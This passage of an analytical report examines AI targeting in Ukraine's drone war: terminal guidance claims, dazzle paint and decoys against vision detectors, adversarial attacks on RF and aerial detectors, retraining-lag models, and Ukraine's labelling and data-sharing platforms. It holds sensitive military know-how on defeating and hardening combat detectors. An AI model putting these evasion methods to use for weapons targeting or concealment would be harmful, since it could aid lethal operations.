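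CSIS also makes the best-known claim about the benefits of this technology, which is that autonomous navigation (a term it uses to include terminal guidance) raises the share of strikes that succeed from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of the interviewees were selling these systems. CSIS doesn't give the number of flights or say whether a drone that crashed before its pilot could select a target counts as a failure.

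The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold gain, which is correct if the success rate starts at 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the gain would be seven- or eightfold. According to the same study, highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of missions without such help, so 75 per cent is 1.5 to 2.5 times their rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making average pilots as good as experts, which is valuable to an army short of pilots, rather than from defeating jamming.

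ISW's sources were much less impressed. One Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested camera guidance for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025 and said it worked "mediocrely" on tactical drones. It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting close enough to a target to use it, and their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. In summer 2024, the head of another Ukrainian drone company had given a reason for the trouble getting close: Russian forces had placed their jammers along the front line rather than near the target, so pilots had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch. Jamming drones that early counters terminal guidance without having to defeat its software.

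Terminal guidance probably helps substantially when the pilot gets a good lock, and the 70–80 per cent figure probably describes favourable conditions. That figure can't have described the average Ukrainian drone in 2024, because the army began buying just 10,000 drones with such software that year, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million that the country produced.

### How long a design lasts

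Accounts of the drone war often quote short intervals without distinguishing how quickly a manufacturer works from how long a product stays useful. Voitka alone has given three such intervals, the last two in *Drone manufacturer* (2026), an interview with TalTech, his old university.

| Statement | Period | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| A development cycle can take 24 hours (Defense One) | July 2024 | The fastest time in which a maker changes its product |
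| Early Ghost Dragons were obsolete "in months" (Biggs) | From 2022 | How long a whole drone design stayed useful |
| An opponent can copy hardware within weeks (CSIS) | To the end of 2024 | How long a maker has a part to itself, though the part may go on working |
| Fibre-optic reach grew from 7 to 20 km (ISW) | Early spring to summer 2025 | How quickly makers improved a design that already worked |
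| Fibre-optic drones remained hard to jam (ISW) | Mid-2024 to August 2025 | The minimum time that a design stayed effective |
| Drones should not become obsolete within a year (TalTech) | March 2026 | A company's aim for future products |
| A sale takes two years on average (TalTech) | March 2026 | How long defence customers take to buy |

The 24-hour figure is a best case for the update lag. A programmer may be able to change a channel list in a day, but a new radio has to be designed, manufactured and delivered. The obsolete Ghost Dragons and the fibre-optic drones show how long a design stayed effective: months for the early Ghost Dragon and more than a year for the fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block by changing frequency. None of these figures measures how long a perception model lasted, so they don't show how often one needs retraining.

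These countermeasures suggest that an army depends on engineers for more than retraining models. KrattWorks has around 70 employees, most of them software, mechanical or electronics engineers and production specialists. Even if a program could retrain every perception model overnight, the company would still need nearly all of them to keep its drones flying through jamming. They would also be hard to replace quickly, since Voitka says that few new graduates can contribute right away and the rest need long training at the company. He hopes to deliver more improvements as software updates to the same airframe, which would shift work towards programmers, though that work would not necessarily involve retraining models.

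### When the receiver is a trained model

Some devices that detect drones by their transmissions turn a stretch of radio signal into an image, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness showing signal strength. An image detector of the kind used for vehicles then draws boxes around the patterns that belong to each type of drone. If a drone maker changes the radio, for whatever reason, the pattern may change too, and the other side's machine-learning engineers then have to retrain the detector.

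An opponent can also make a detector miss drones on purpose. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (December 2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues reported what they believe is the first physical attack on such detectors. They trained five image detectors on the signals of four Chinese-made drones, then used a second transmitter to add a weak interfering signal computed to hide one type. The detectors missed between 0.2 and 9.6 per cent of that drone's signals without the interference, and between 71.5 and 100 per cent with it. They still found most signals from the other three drones, so a person watching the screen would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

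Unlike ordinary jamming, this attack worked with a weak signal. In the computer simulations, the added signal had a tenth of the power of the drone's own, and random noise made almost no difference. The weakness is in what the models had learned, so a stronger receiver would not necessarily fix it. Gazit and colleagues suggest training detectors on such attacks, which is a machine-learning engineer's job, or adding a separate check for unusual signals.

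The experiments took place in conditions far from those of a battlefield. The drones stood idle in an office, 3 to 7 metres from the antenna, and the published transmission tests cover one type of drone. The attackers also knew which kinds of detector they faced. When simulated attackers lacked that knowledge, average precision for the hidden drone fell from between 90 and 98 to between 33 and 64, a serious but partial loss. For another of the four drones, two of the five detectors were barely affected. The experiments make it plausible that radio detectors will need retraining against deliberate deception, but they do not show how often.

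### The contest in 2026

Jamming remained central to the drone war in 2026. The Ukrainian maker Skyfall upgraded its Vampire, a six-rotor night bomber, to resist jamming, and according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones learned to shrug off Russian jamming*, crews could now use it to attack the jammers. Russia also put jammers on its drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, as saying that some of the long-range drones that bombard Ukrainian cities now carry one at the rear to jam pursuing interceptors. A US analyst considered the early results mixed. Both sides also have interceptors that can lock on to a target, after which jamming has little effect on them.

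Camera guidance has spread since ISW's sources dismissed it, though not as far as its makers hoped. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer with Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides could build fully autonomous drones but did not use them widely. The developer expected that to change within 18 months. ISW researcher Kateryna Stepanenko said that Russian operators still chose the target and then let the drone pursue it. Companies were also still releasing alternatives to satellite navigation. Biggs reported that the Canadian firm SPARC AI launched one for soldiers in September 2026.

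Target recognition was weaker. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. A new radio would get such a drone to the tank, but a pilot would still have to identify the tank for it.

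## Striped Russian trucks: paint that forces retraining

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with black and white stripes began to appear on social media. The trucks carry supplies well behind the front, where Ukrainian forces had started to hunt them using drones with cameras and recognition software. Retraining that software might counter the paint, but fitting a new radio would not.

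### Stripes, swirls and orange paint

Ukraine's "middle strikes" reach up to 200 km behind the front line, on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph report, says that such strikes quadrupled between February and May, and that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May.

Many of the reports mention the Hornet, an American polystyrene drone that Ukraine has flown since the spring. Sources put its price at either $4,600 or $6,000. According to the Telegraph, its developers trained the targeting software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone dives on it without further steering. One person could therefore oversee several drones.

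Accounts differ on how much the software decides. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that people fly to a target area, where onboard computers take over, recognise military equipment and mark it for attack. Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Both accounts can be true if the software proposes targets and a person approves them. The paint matters more when operators rely on the software to find targets. If the detector misses a painted truck, an operator watching all the video can still spot it, but an operator who has six drones and looks at a screen only when the software marks something will miss it.

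The first report of a striped truck seems to be from 30 May, when the Ukrainian publication Defense Express described a KamAZ, according to Khomenko of the news site UNITED24 Media. By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had pictures of two makes of truck and two patterns, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres. It resembled the "dazzle" paint that British warships wore from 1917 to make their course and speed hard to judge.

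The swirls probably appeared because different workshops painted the trucks differently. RFE/RL suggested that they might show the pattern already evolving, but this is doubtful because Newdick's date puts both patterns in circulation within about two days of the first report. That was too soon for Ukraine to have retrained a model and for Russian crews to have noticed. The swirls therefore can't be used to estimate how long the countermeasure works.

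Brave1's spokesperson said Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but would not discuss specifics. That suggests Ukraine changes something in response, though it could be the models, the sensors or the way operators search.

Towards the end of the summer, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol, reported that Russian military trucks in occupied territory were changing colour again, from blue to orange. In TSN's *Россияне начали красить военные грузовики в другой цвет*, he said he did not know whether the army had run out of blue paint or wanted to confuse the drones. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* offers another explanation, that both colours are typical of road-building and municipal vehicles. An orange army truck could therefore deceive a person as well as a detector. Retraining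 would also be riskier than for stripes, since a model that learned to treat orange trucks as military would start flagging road crews.

A Russian cargo ship in Istanbul also has dazzle paint. UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж* reports that even Russian commentators doubted it would do much.

### Why stripes can fool a detector

A detector adds up many pieces of evidence and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. In a much simplified detector, a truck's outline, its green paint and its dark, round wheels each add one point. The total starts at −1, because most parts of an image contain no truck, so a green truck scores 2 points. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−x) for a total of x, turns this into a confidence of 0.88.

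Stripes remove the green as a cue, which leaves 1 point and a confidence of 0.73. Stripes across the wheels remove the wheels as a cue too, and the confidence falls to 0.50. If the stripes also resemble something the model has learned to ignore, such as the shadow of a fence, they may subtract another point, which lowers the confidence to 0.27. A program that discards every box below 0.5 would then not report the truck.

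Real detectors combine thousands of unnamed features, but they can fail in the same way. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint puts the trucks outside the range of images the model has learned from. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model depends on very specific features.

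How much the stripes lower a truck's score depends on what the model learned. If the outline had been worth three points, the striped truck would have stayed above the threshold. A developer can encourage a model to rely on the outline by training it on muddy, burnt and snow-covered trucks, so that green paint stops being a reliable clue. But on a road shared with civilian traffic, the outline may show only that the object is a truck. The army's KamAZ has similar civilian versions, and its colour or a painted Z may be what marks it as military. A model that ignores paint entirely could flag civilian vehicles, which is why De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, warned against training a model on army buses in a way that makes it flag school buses too.

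People are much harder to fool with stripes. An operator who has never seen a zebra-striped truck still recognizes it as a truck, and notices it sooner than a dark green one. Newdick points out that the paint therefore makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking. He also expects the paint to matter mainly while a drone is searching, before the tracker takes over.

Thermal cameras offer another way round the paint because they detect the warmth of a truck's engine and body. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a reprint of a France 24 report, an analyst named Marijan says that stripes offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. That is probably right for ordinary paint, although black surfaces warm up more than white ones in strong sun, so the stripes might show faintly. Nick Reynolds,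 a researcher at the London think tank RUSI, was less definite. In the extract that RUSI (2026) published under the same title, he said the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

No public measurement shows how well the paint worked. A proper test would count all the striped and green trucks on the same roads, including those the detector missed, and compare the share of each that the same detector found. Ukraine may have the footage for this, but it has good reason to keep the results secret.

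The public has only opinions, some of them from interested parties. SOFX reports that Defense Express expected little effect beyond a psychological one, especially if the operator was using a thermal camera. A Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk told UNITED24 Media that the paint would not stop his side from burning the trucks. A Russian blogger in the France 24 report also doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms, but said only combat would show whether they did. Videos of burning striped trucks would not settle the question, because they would leave out any trucks that drones flew over without noticing.

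### Tyres on wings, painted aircraft and mannequins

Russia had tried something similar on its aircraft. Around August 2023, crews began laying old tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers parked in the open. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* called this a cheap improvisation of unknown effect, and suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat image for missiles that find targets by matching images.

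Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation in September 2024. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that she said, during a discussion of AI, that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane when there are tyres on its wings. She gave no failure rate and was describing vision models in general. Her remark makes the tyres a plausible countermeasure, but it doesn't show that they saved a bomber.

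The fix depends on how the missile recognises aircraft. A missile that compares its camera view with a stored picture may need only a newer picture, while one with a trained detector needs training examples of aircraft under tyres. The ground crew can remove the tyres overnight, so the attacker has to prepare for aircraft with and without them.

Decoys cause false alarms instead of missed objects. Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. In the autumn of 2026 they were placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes these trucks along supply roads and more mannequins in small dugouts, and says there are no reliable data on whether the decoys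 work.

Suppose a stretch of road has ten real gun teams and ten fake ones. A detector that flags all twenty as real has a recall of 100 per cent, but half its detections are wrong. If Ukraine sends a Hornet drone at each detection, it uses ten drones, worth about $50,000, on mannequins. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat, but it has published no error rate. The claim is more believable for a painted outline, which has no height and no warm engine, than for a mannequin in a real pickup that a soldier has just parked.

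### What survives printing and flight

Researchers have measured a related trick, in which a pattern computed to confuse a detector is printed and put on a vehicle. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The attacker's patch goes on the roof of a car. They recorded the average confidence each detector gave to the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting a car.

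| Detector | No patch | Patch computed against the original detector | The same kind of patch, printed and stuck on a car | Patch computed against the detector in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on other aerial images | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Trained by the ARMOR method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Printing the patch did not weaken the attack here. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the same street raised the detector's confidence somewhat, but not above the threshold. That gain disappeared when the attacker computed a patch against the fine-tuned detector.

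ARMOR trains on the same images and labels in a different way. During part of the training, it blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the detector cannot rely on the background. It also places a patch of random pixels on every car, which teaches the detector to recognise cars with odd patches without ever seeing the attacker's pattern. A detector trained this way starts to draw boxes around the wrong things, so a last phase mixes the full images back in. Even against the strongest of several attacks, the average confidence was 0.48, just under the threshold.

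Retraining could still work on the striped trucks, because a Ukrainian engineer would retrain on pictures of the stripes, whereas none of the experiment's fine-tuning images showed a patch. The experiment shows that more pictures of ordinary cars give little protection against a pattern missing from the training images, though the amount of protection varied with the setting. On drone footage of a car park, with the patch added by computer, fine-tuning raised the confidence from 0.04 to 0.55, and ARMOR raised it to 0.73. But on images with motion blur and no patch, the ARMOR detector's confidence was 0.65, against 0.95 for the fine-tuned one, which matters for a moving drone.

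Lowering the confidence threshold may sometimes be enough. The fine-tuned detector gave the cars an average confidence of only 0.14 against the patch computed to defeat it, but its average precision was still 95 out of 100, which means the cars still ranked above nearly everything else in the picture. An engineer could have recovered most of the cars on that street by lowering the threshold. The change takes minutes and could serve as a stopgap, though it might produce many false alarms on a busier road.

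Russian crews probably painted their stripes by eye, so the closest comparison may be the patch of random pixels that Wang and colleagues used as a control. In the car park, that patch lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence only from 0.94 to 0.93. This suggests that an unfamiliar pattern can have little effect on a detector if nobody has computed it to deceive one. The comparison is limited, though, because the patch covered only part of a roof, while the Russian paint covers nearly the whole truck.

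Height makes computed patterns less effective. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patterns for a camera looking almost straight down, using only colours their printer could reproduce. Their pattern had 256 cells across 2 metres, and each image pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground, so the camera blurred about seven cells together across each pixel. In simulation, the pattern fooled detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control patch of the same size. Much of the apparent success of such patches came from placing an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

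The pattern did better against some models that classify every pixel instead of drawing boxes, with a gain of up to 12 points. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they photographed printed versions, but their test was too weak to settle whether those versions work. It could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, a range that includes the 12.1 per cent predicted by the simulation. Earlier results conflict. Shrestha and colleagues cite Hartnett and colleagues, who found printed attacks from above much harder than expected, and Woo and Lee, who found a large gap between digital and physical results. They also cite Du and colleagues, whose patches worked on real cars.

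Broad stripes should remain visible from greater heights than fine computed patterns. At 5.6 cm per pixel, a 20 cm wide stripe still spans three or four pixels.

The attacker also has to guess which detector the drone carries. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed patterns for clothing and tested them on rendered images of people. A pattern computed against one detector hid the wearer from it 93 per cent of the time, but from two other detectors only 40 and 56 per cent of the time. When they left out training for different viewing distances, the success rate against the first detector fell from 93 to 59 per cent. A drone approaching a truck passes through many distances, and a pattern that works at one may fail at another.

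### How often retraining pays

The experiments are too far from the Ukrainian roads to supply a recall for striped trucks. Invented inputs can still show how speed matters. Suppose that a detector finds 80 per cent of trucks when its training covers their current paint, a recall of 0.8, and 30 per cent when it does not. The opponent repaints every 28 days. If the update lag is L days, the model is out of date for L days in every 28:

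average recall = 0.8 − 0.5 × L/28

With a lag of 7 days, average recall is 0.8 − 0.5 × 7/28 = 0.675. With a lag of 21 days, it is 0.425. With a lag of 28 days or more, the update comes too late to help, and recall stays at 0.3. If 1,000 trucks pass evenly over the 28 days, an update on day 7 finds 375 trucks that the old model would have missed, one on day 21 finds 125, and one on day 28 finds none, though all three take the same amount of work.

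A fixed schedule flatters the side that retrains, because a real opponent may wait to see whether the paint still works. Suppose he repaints 7 days after each update. Each cycle then has L days at 0.3 and 7 days at 0.8:

average recall = (0.3 × L + 0.8 × 7)/(L + 7)

| Update lag | Average recall if the opponent repaints every 28 days | Average recall if he repaints 7 days after each update |
|---|---|---|
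| 3.5 days | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 7 days | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| 21 days | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 28 days | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Against the opponent who reacts, cutting the lag from 7 days to 3.5 raises average recall by 0.08. It also shortens the cycle from 14 days to 10.5, so the engineers have to produce about 35 updates a year instead of 26, and the opponent has to repaint as often. When the lag is 28 days, he does less harm than an opponent who repaints on a fixed schedule, because he leaves each coat on until a model has learned it.

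These figures rest on five assumptions: the whole fleet changes paint in a day, all drones receive the update together, retraining fully restores recall without adding false alarms, the reacting opponent notices each update, and old patterns do not return. If stripes did return, a model whose training data still included them would recognise them on the first day.

The assumption about how much of the fleet is painted probably matters most. The public photographs show a handful of painted trucks. If one truck in ten has the new paint, an outdated model's overall recall falls only from 0.8 to 0.75, so even an instant update would gain just 0.05. An engineer might reasonably wait until more trucks are painted or the model needs retraining for another reason.

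Training a model to be less brittle can partly make up for slower retraining. If a method like ARMOR raised recall on unknown paint from 0.3 to 0.6, average recall on the fixed schedule with a 21-day lag would be 0.65, almost as good as the brittle model's with a 7-day lag.

### Painting a fleet against collecting pictures

Humphreys told RFE/RL that the detector would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". For a large fleet, though, repainting may take more labour than retraining. If two soldiers need half a day to paint a truck, a fleet of 500 takes 500 person-days, and each truck is out of service while its paint dries. Labelling 3,000 images at one minute each would take 50 hours, or about 6 person-days. If five people also spend a working week collecting images and training, testing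 and installing the model, the update takes about 31 person-days in total. On these assumed figures, repainting and retraining take the same labour at about 30 trucks.

Engineers' time is scarcer than painters' time, though, because almost any soldier can paint a truck, while few people can retrain a detector and those few have other work. Newdick recalls Moore warning that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern arrived. The painters can also give every truck its own design without extra work. Training the model on individual patterns is then hopeless, and the engineer has to teach it to ignore paint. That may need doing only once, but it increases the danger to civilian trucks.

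Zebra stripes also carry a risk for the side that paints them. Newdick suggests that a drone could be trained to look for them, since no civilian truck on those roads has them. A retrained detector might then find striped trucks more easily than green ones, and crews would have to repaint the striped trucks even if they had no new pattern ready.

Retraining may also take fewer images than Humphreys expects, since Stein and colleagues managed with 24 of each vehicle type, and engineers can render pictures of a new paint scheme on a computer. Real footage is harder to get at short notice. Three thousand frames from thirty encounters contain far less variety than three thousand separate sightings. The old detector also can't reliably pick out the useful recordings, because they show the trucks it misses. Until there is a new model, somebody has to watch the video and find those trucks.

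## Ukraine's combat data: who collects it, labels it and trains on it

The clearest published interval for any step of retraining is for sound rather than video. According to CSIS, the team behind Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network, needs about a week to record enough audio of a new type of drone. CSIS doesn't say how long the team then spends on training and testing before it upgrades the stations remotely, so the full update must take longer than a week.

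### Why sound is an easy case

A Zvook station costs about $500 and consists of a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates sound and a computer the size of a shoebox. The software comes from Respeecher, a Ukrainian start-up that made synthetic voices for Hollywood before the war. The software first separates possible threats from cars, birds and people, then sorts them into classes such as helicopters, cruise missiles and drones with petrol engines.

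The stations stay in one place and use similar equipment, so a recording of a new drone differs from older recordings mainly in the engine sound. Video from two drone flights can differ in height, angle, lens and light even when the target is the same. The stations also record new drones without anyone having to look for them. They pick up drones up to 4.8 km away. A drone flying directly over a station at an assumed 180 km/h stays in range for about three minutes, so one flight over ten stations gives the team about half an hour of sound.

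Labelling also takes little work, because one label can cover a whole recording and nobody has to draw boxes around objects. If the drone crashes or is shot down, the wreckage can confirm what it was. Changing an engine's noise costs an attacker more than repainting a truck, though he could fit a different engine. He could also fly the drone too high for the microphones to pick up, and retraining wouldn't help with that.

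Few vision models have all these advantages. A strike drone is usually destroyed on its first mission, and its footage survives only if someone received and saved it.

### From roadside cameras to drone video

The Avengers team, which now works on video analysis for Ukraine's defence ministry, started in 2022 as a group of volunteers. They collected footage of Russian columns from fixed roadside cameras, labelled it and trained models to recognise the vehicles. After the Russians retreated from the north, their vehicles no longer drove freely past cameras in most areas. The footage and the models became much less useful, even though the Russians had not disguised their vehicles. The team had to start again with drone video, in which the same tank might fill the frame or cover a few pixels.

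Today an image can reach the team through Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, which shows enemy positions on a shared map. A reconnaissance drone's video goes into Vezha, Delta's streaming service, where several operators can watch it together. They log what they see, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike, and attach a screenshot. Software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them, so that people watch the busy ones first. The software also reviews the hardest recordings, which are from high altitude or have poor resolution, but people handle clear low-altitude video because computing power is limited.

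A logged event already resembles a label, since it has a picture, a class and a time, but CSIS doesn't say whether the team uses the logs as labels. It does describe a large "universal military data set", labelled to a common standard that covers attributes such as resolution and season, from which the team can filter smaller sets.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says that a detection system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Janes dates the statement to 10 August 2026. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and the 70 per cent depends on how it counted the targets. For example, if videos show 100 Russian vehicles, analysts notice 80 and the software finds 56 of those 80, its recall measured against the analysts is 70 per cent.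 If it also missed the 20 vehicles the analysts overlooked, its real recall is 56 per cent. The ministry's figure is plausible for targets that people can see, but it can't be compared with recall on a test site where every vehicle's position has been recorded.

Much footage never gets this far. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that recordings are often scattered across units and separate databases. Some organisations outside the ministry also collect footage. ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* describes OCHI, a non-profit system that brings together video from more than 15,000 drone crews.

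### Five million frames behind a locked door

In March 2026, Ukraine announced that it would open its battlefield data to allies. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January, said the collection held "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. By August the ministry put the total at 5 million frames, and by September at more than 5 million. No one outside the ministry appears to have published a count.

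Five million labelled pictures is a large set, but it equals only 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. If the 9,000 Ukrainian drones that Euromaidan Press describes all recorded simultaneously at that rate, they would produce 5 million frames in about 19 seconds. Almost everything the drones film therefore stays unlabelled. That may not be a loss, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but somebody has to decide which frames are worth keeping.

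The ministry lets companies train on the frames through a platform called Avengers Labs. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product's camera, resolution and flying height, then train its model inside the ministry's protected environment. Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia and must not be under sanctions, among other conditions that the Ukrainian cabinet set in March 2026. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), citing the ministry, reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies now train models there and that three products made with the platform are in use at the front.

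A separate facility, the Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. Ukrainian ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute set it up with Palantir, the company that built Maven's platform. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026) reports that the Dataroom holds daylight and thermal images of drones in varied weather and at different times of day. Its main purpose is to help interceptors find Shahed-type attack drones.

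Britain is the first foreign state to get access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, notes that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but not the infrastructure for training on it. The British defence ministry will choose up to 12 companies, which must then pass Ukrainian export-control checks. On 25 September, more than six months after Fedorov's announcement, the ministry had still not chosen them. The two governments had to agree on who could get access and under what conditions, and software had little to do with the wait.

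The British companies will not have direct access to the images or be able to download them. This protects Ukrainian soldiers, because a video can reveal where a unit operates and how it chooses targets. It also makes a model's errors harder to diagnose. When a model misses a truck, an engineer normally looks at the picture to see whether the truck was hidden, the label was wrong or the box around it was drawn too tightly. Without the picture, the engineer has to rely on test scores and the ministry's staff.

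The ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release, again to protect soldiers, but has not published how long the delay is. If it were three weeks, and a company needed another week to train, test and install a model, an opponent who repaints every 28 days would have repainted by the time the update was ready. Companies can still use the platform to train a model to recognise a Russian howitzer in winter, but urgent updates may have to come from Ukraine's own teams, if they get the footage sooner.

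Access to the data also affects how much a state depends on particular engineers. If the staff of one company refuse to retrain a model, another of the 30 can train a replacement on the same frames, and a British company may soon be able to as well. The ministry's data team is harder to replace because all these companies need it to select footage, maintain the labels and run the platform.

Britain has also found a domestic use for Ukrainian data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a pilot project that turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor to protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence".

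### Who draws the boxes

Volunteers and private firms helped the ministry with its early labelling. In recent statements, the ministry describes the frames as annotated but does not say who annotated them, so it is unclear how the work is now divided among soldiers, paid contractors and software.

Software does some of the labelling. The Avengers team built models to help analysts label, but first needed a large hand-labelled collection to train those models. Usually, a model proposes boxes and classes, and a person accepts, moves or deletes them. Software can also carry a box from one frame to the next while the person watches for mistakes. This saves the most time on familiar objects in clear view and the least on objects the old model misses, such as a newly painted truck. Large general-purpose models may reduce that problem, since they can look for an object from a written description.

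Labelling combat footage also requires knowledge that a casual labeller doesn't have. Two types of armoured vehicle may differ by a few pixels, and a burnt-out hull can look intact from above. An outsider who joins a volunteer effort might mislabel footage on purpose, so someone has to check the work.

A National Guard AI developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling data, cleaning it and training on it are always the most expensive and slowest part of making a good model. In his experience, label quality matters far more than model quality. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and said his company had trained its system on "millions" of videos. But he also credited consistent, high-quality training, so the two men may not disagree much.

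If each frame took a minute, labelling 5 million frames from scratch would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 46 people, which a state at war can manage. Assisted labelling would reduce the time, and after the initial set is labelled, only new material needs labelling.

The American company Enabled Intelligence sells data it has already labelled. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the company's new collection comes from more than half a million hours of video, with labels for flying objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, would not say where the footage came from or which defence agencies his company works with. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can buy the collection.

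The number of hours of footage doesn't show how many frames were labelled. Half a million hours at 30 frames a second is 54 billion frames, and labelling them by hand at a minute each would take 900 million hours. Either people labelled a small sample or software did nearly all of the labelling. Kant says the labels are validated, but a buyer can't tell how much of the collection is reliable without knowing how many frames people checked.

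Enabled Intelligence also holds the NGA's big seven-year labelling contract, so at least one large customer still expects to need a lot of labelling.

### Many small models

Ukrainian developers favour small, specialised models partly because they can update each one quickly and partly for their accuracy, though CSIS gives no accuracy scores. A developer known as "Jack", who also works for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that night-time thermal video differs from daylight video. Each task needs its own training and testing.

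Training a separate model for each combination of camera and height multiplies the number of retrainings. Suppose a force uses five daylight cameras and three thermal ones, each at two heights. It has 16 models, ten of them for daylight. If the enemy repaints its trucks, all ten daylight models need retraining. If the force buys another camera, it needs two new models, one for each height, but doesn't have to retrain the other 16.

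If the paint changes every month and two new cameras are added each year, the small models need 124 training runs a year, while one large model would need 14. For simplicity, this count leaves out monthly retraining of the new cameras' models. At half a day of an engineer's time per run, the small models would take 62 days of work a year and the large model 7. Neither is much for an army, and the runs are so similar that a program could start most of them.

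A drawback of the large model is that the tester has to check it on all 16 kinds of footage every time it changes, in case it has improved on striped trucks but become worse on thermal images. A small model that gets worse affects only the results for its own camera and height.

Collecting examples is the harder part. Each of the ten daylight models ideally needs pictures of the new paint from its own camera and height, and one of those cameras may not have filmed a repainted truck yet. With shared footage, the ministry can label a new vehicle once for everybody, but each of the 30 companies still has to retrain, test and install its own models.

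Companies can also train models without the ministry's data. ZIR trained its targeting software on publicly available images, and others use video from their own flights.

### What the footage leaves out

Fighting produces footage without extra effort, but the footage is not a representative sample of what is on the battlefield. Commanders send drones where they expect to find the enemy, and operators keep the camera on any vehicle they see, so one careless crew may appear in thousands of frames. Vezha's ranking adds to this bias if labellers draw mainly on the busy streams. A truck that no one noticed under its netting gets no label. If its frame is used for training, the truck counts as background, and the model is trained not to detect it.

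The collection may also contain too few pictures of empty fields. A model trained mostly on pictures with a target in them may mistake sheds and shadows for targets when it searches open country. That is fairly easy to fix, because drones film empty ground all day, but finding the vehicles that everyone missed is much harder. In a trial, an army can get round this problem by hiding its own vehicles in known places, though those vehicles and the way they are hidden may differ from the enemy's.

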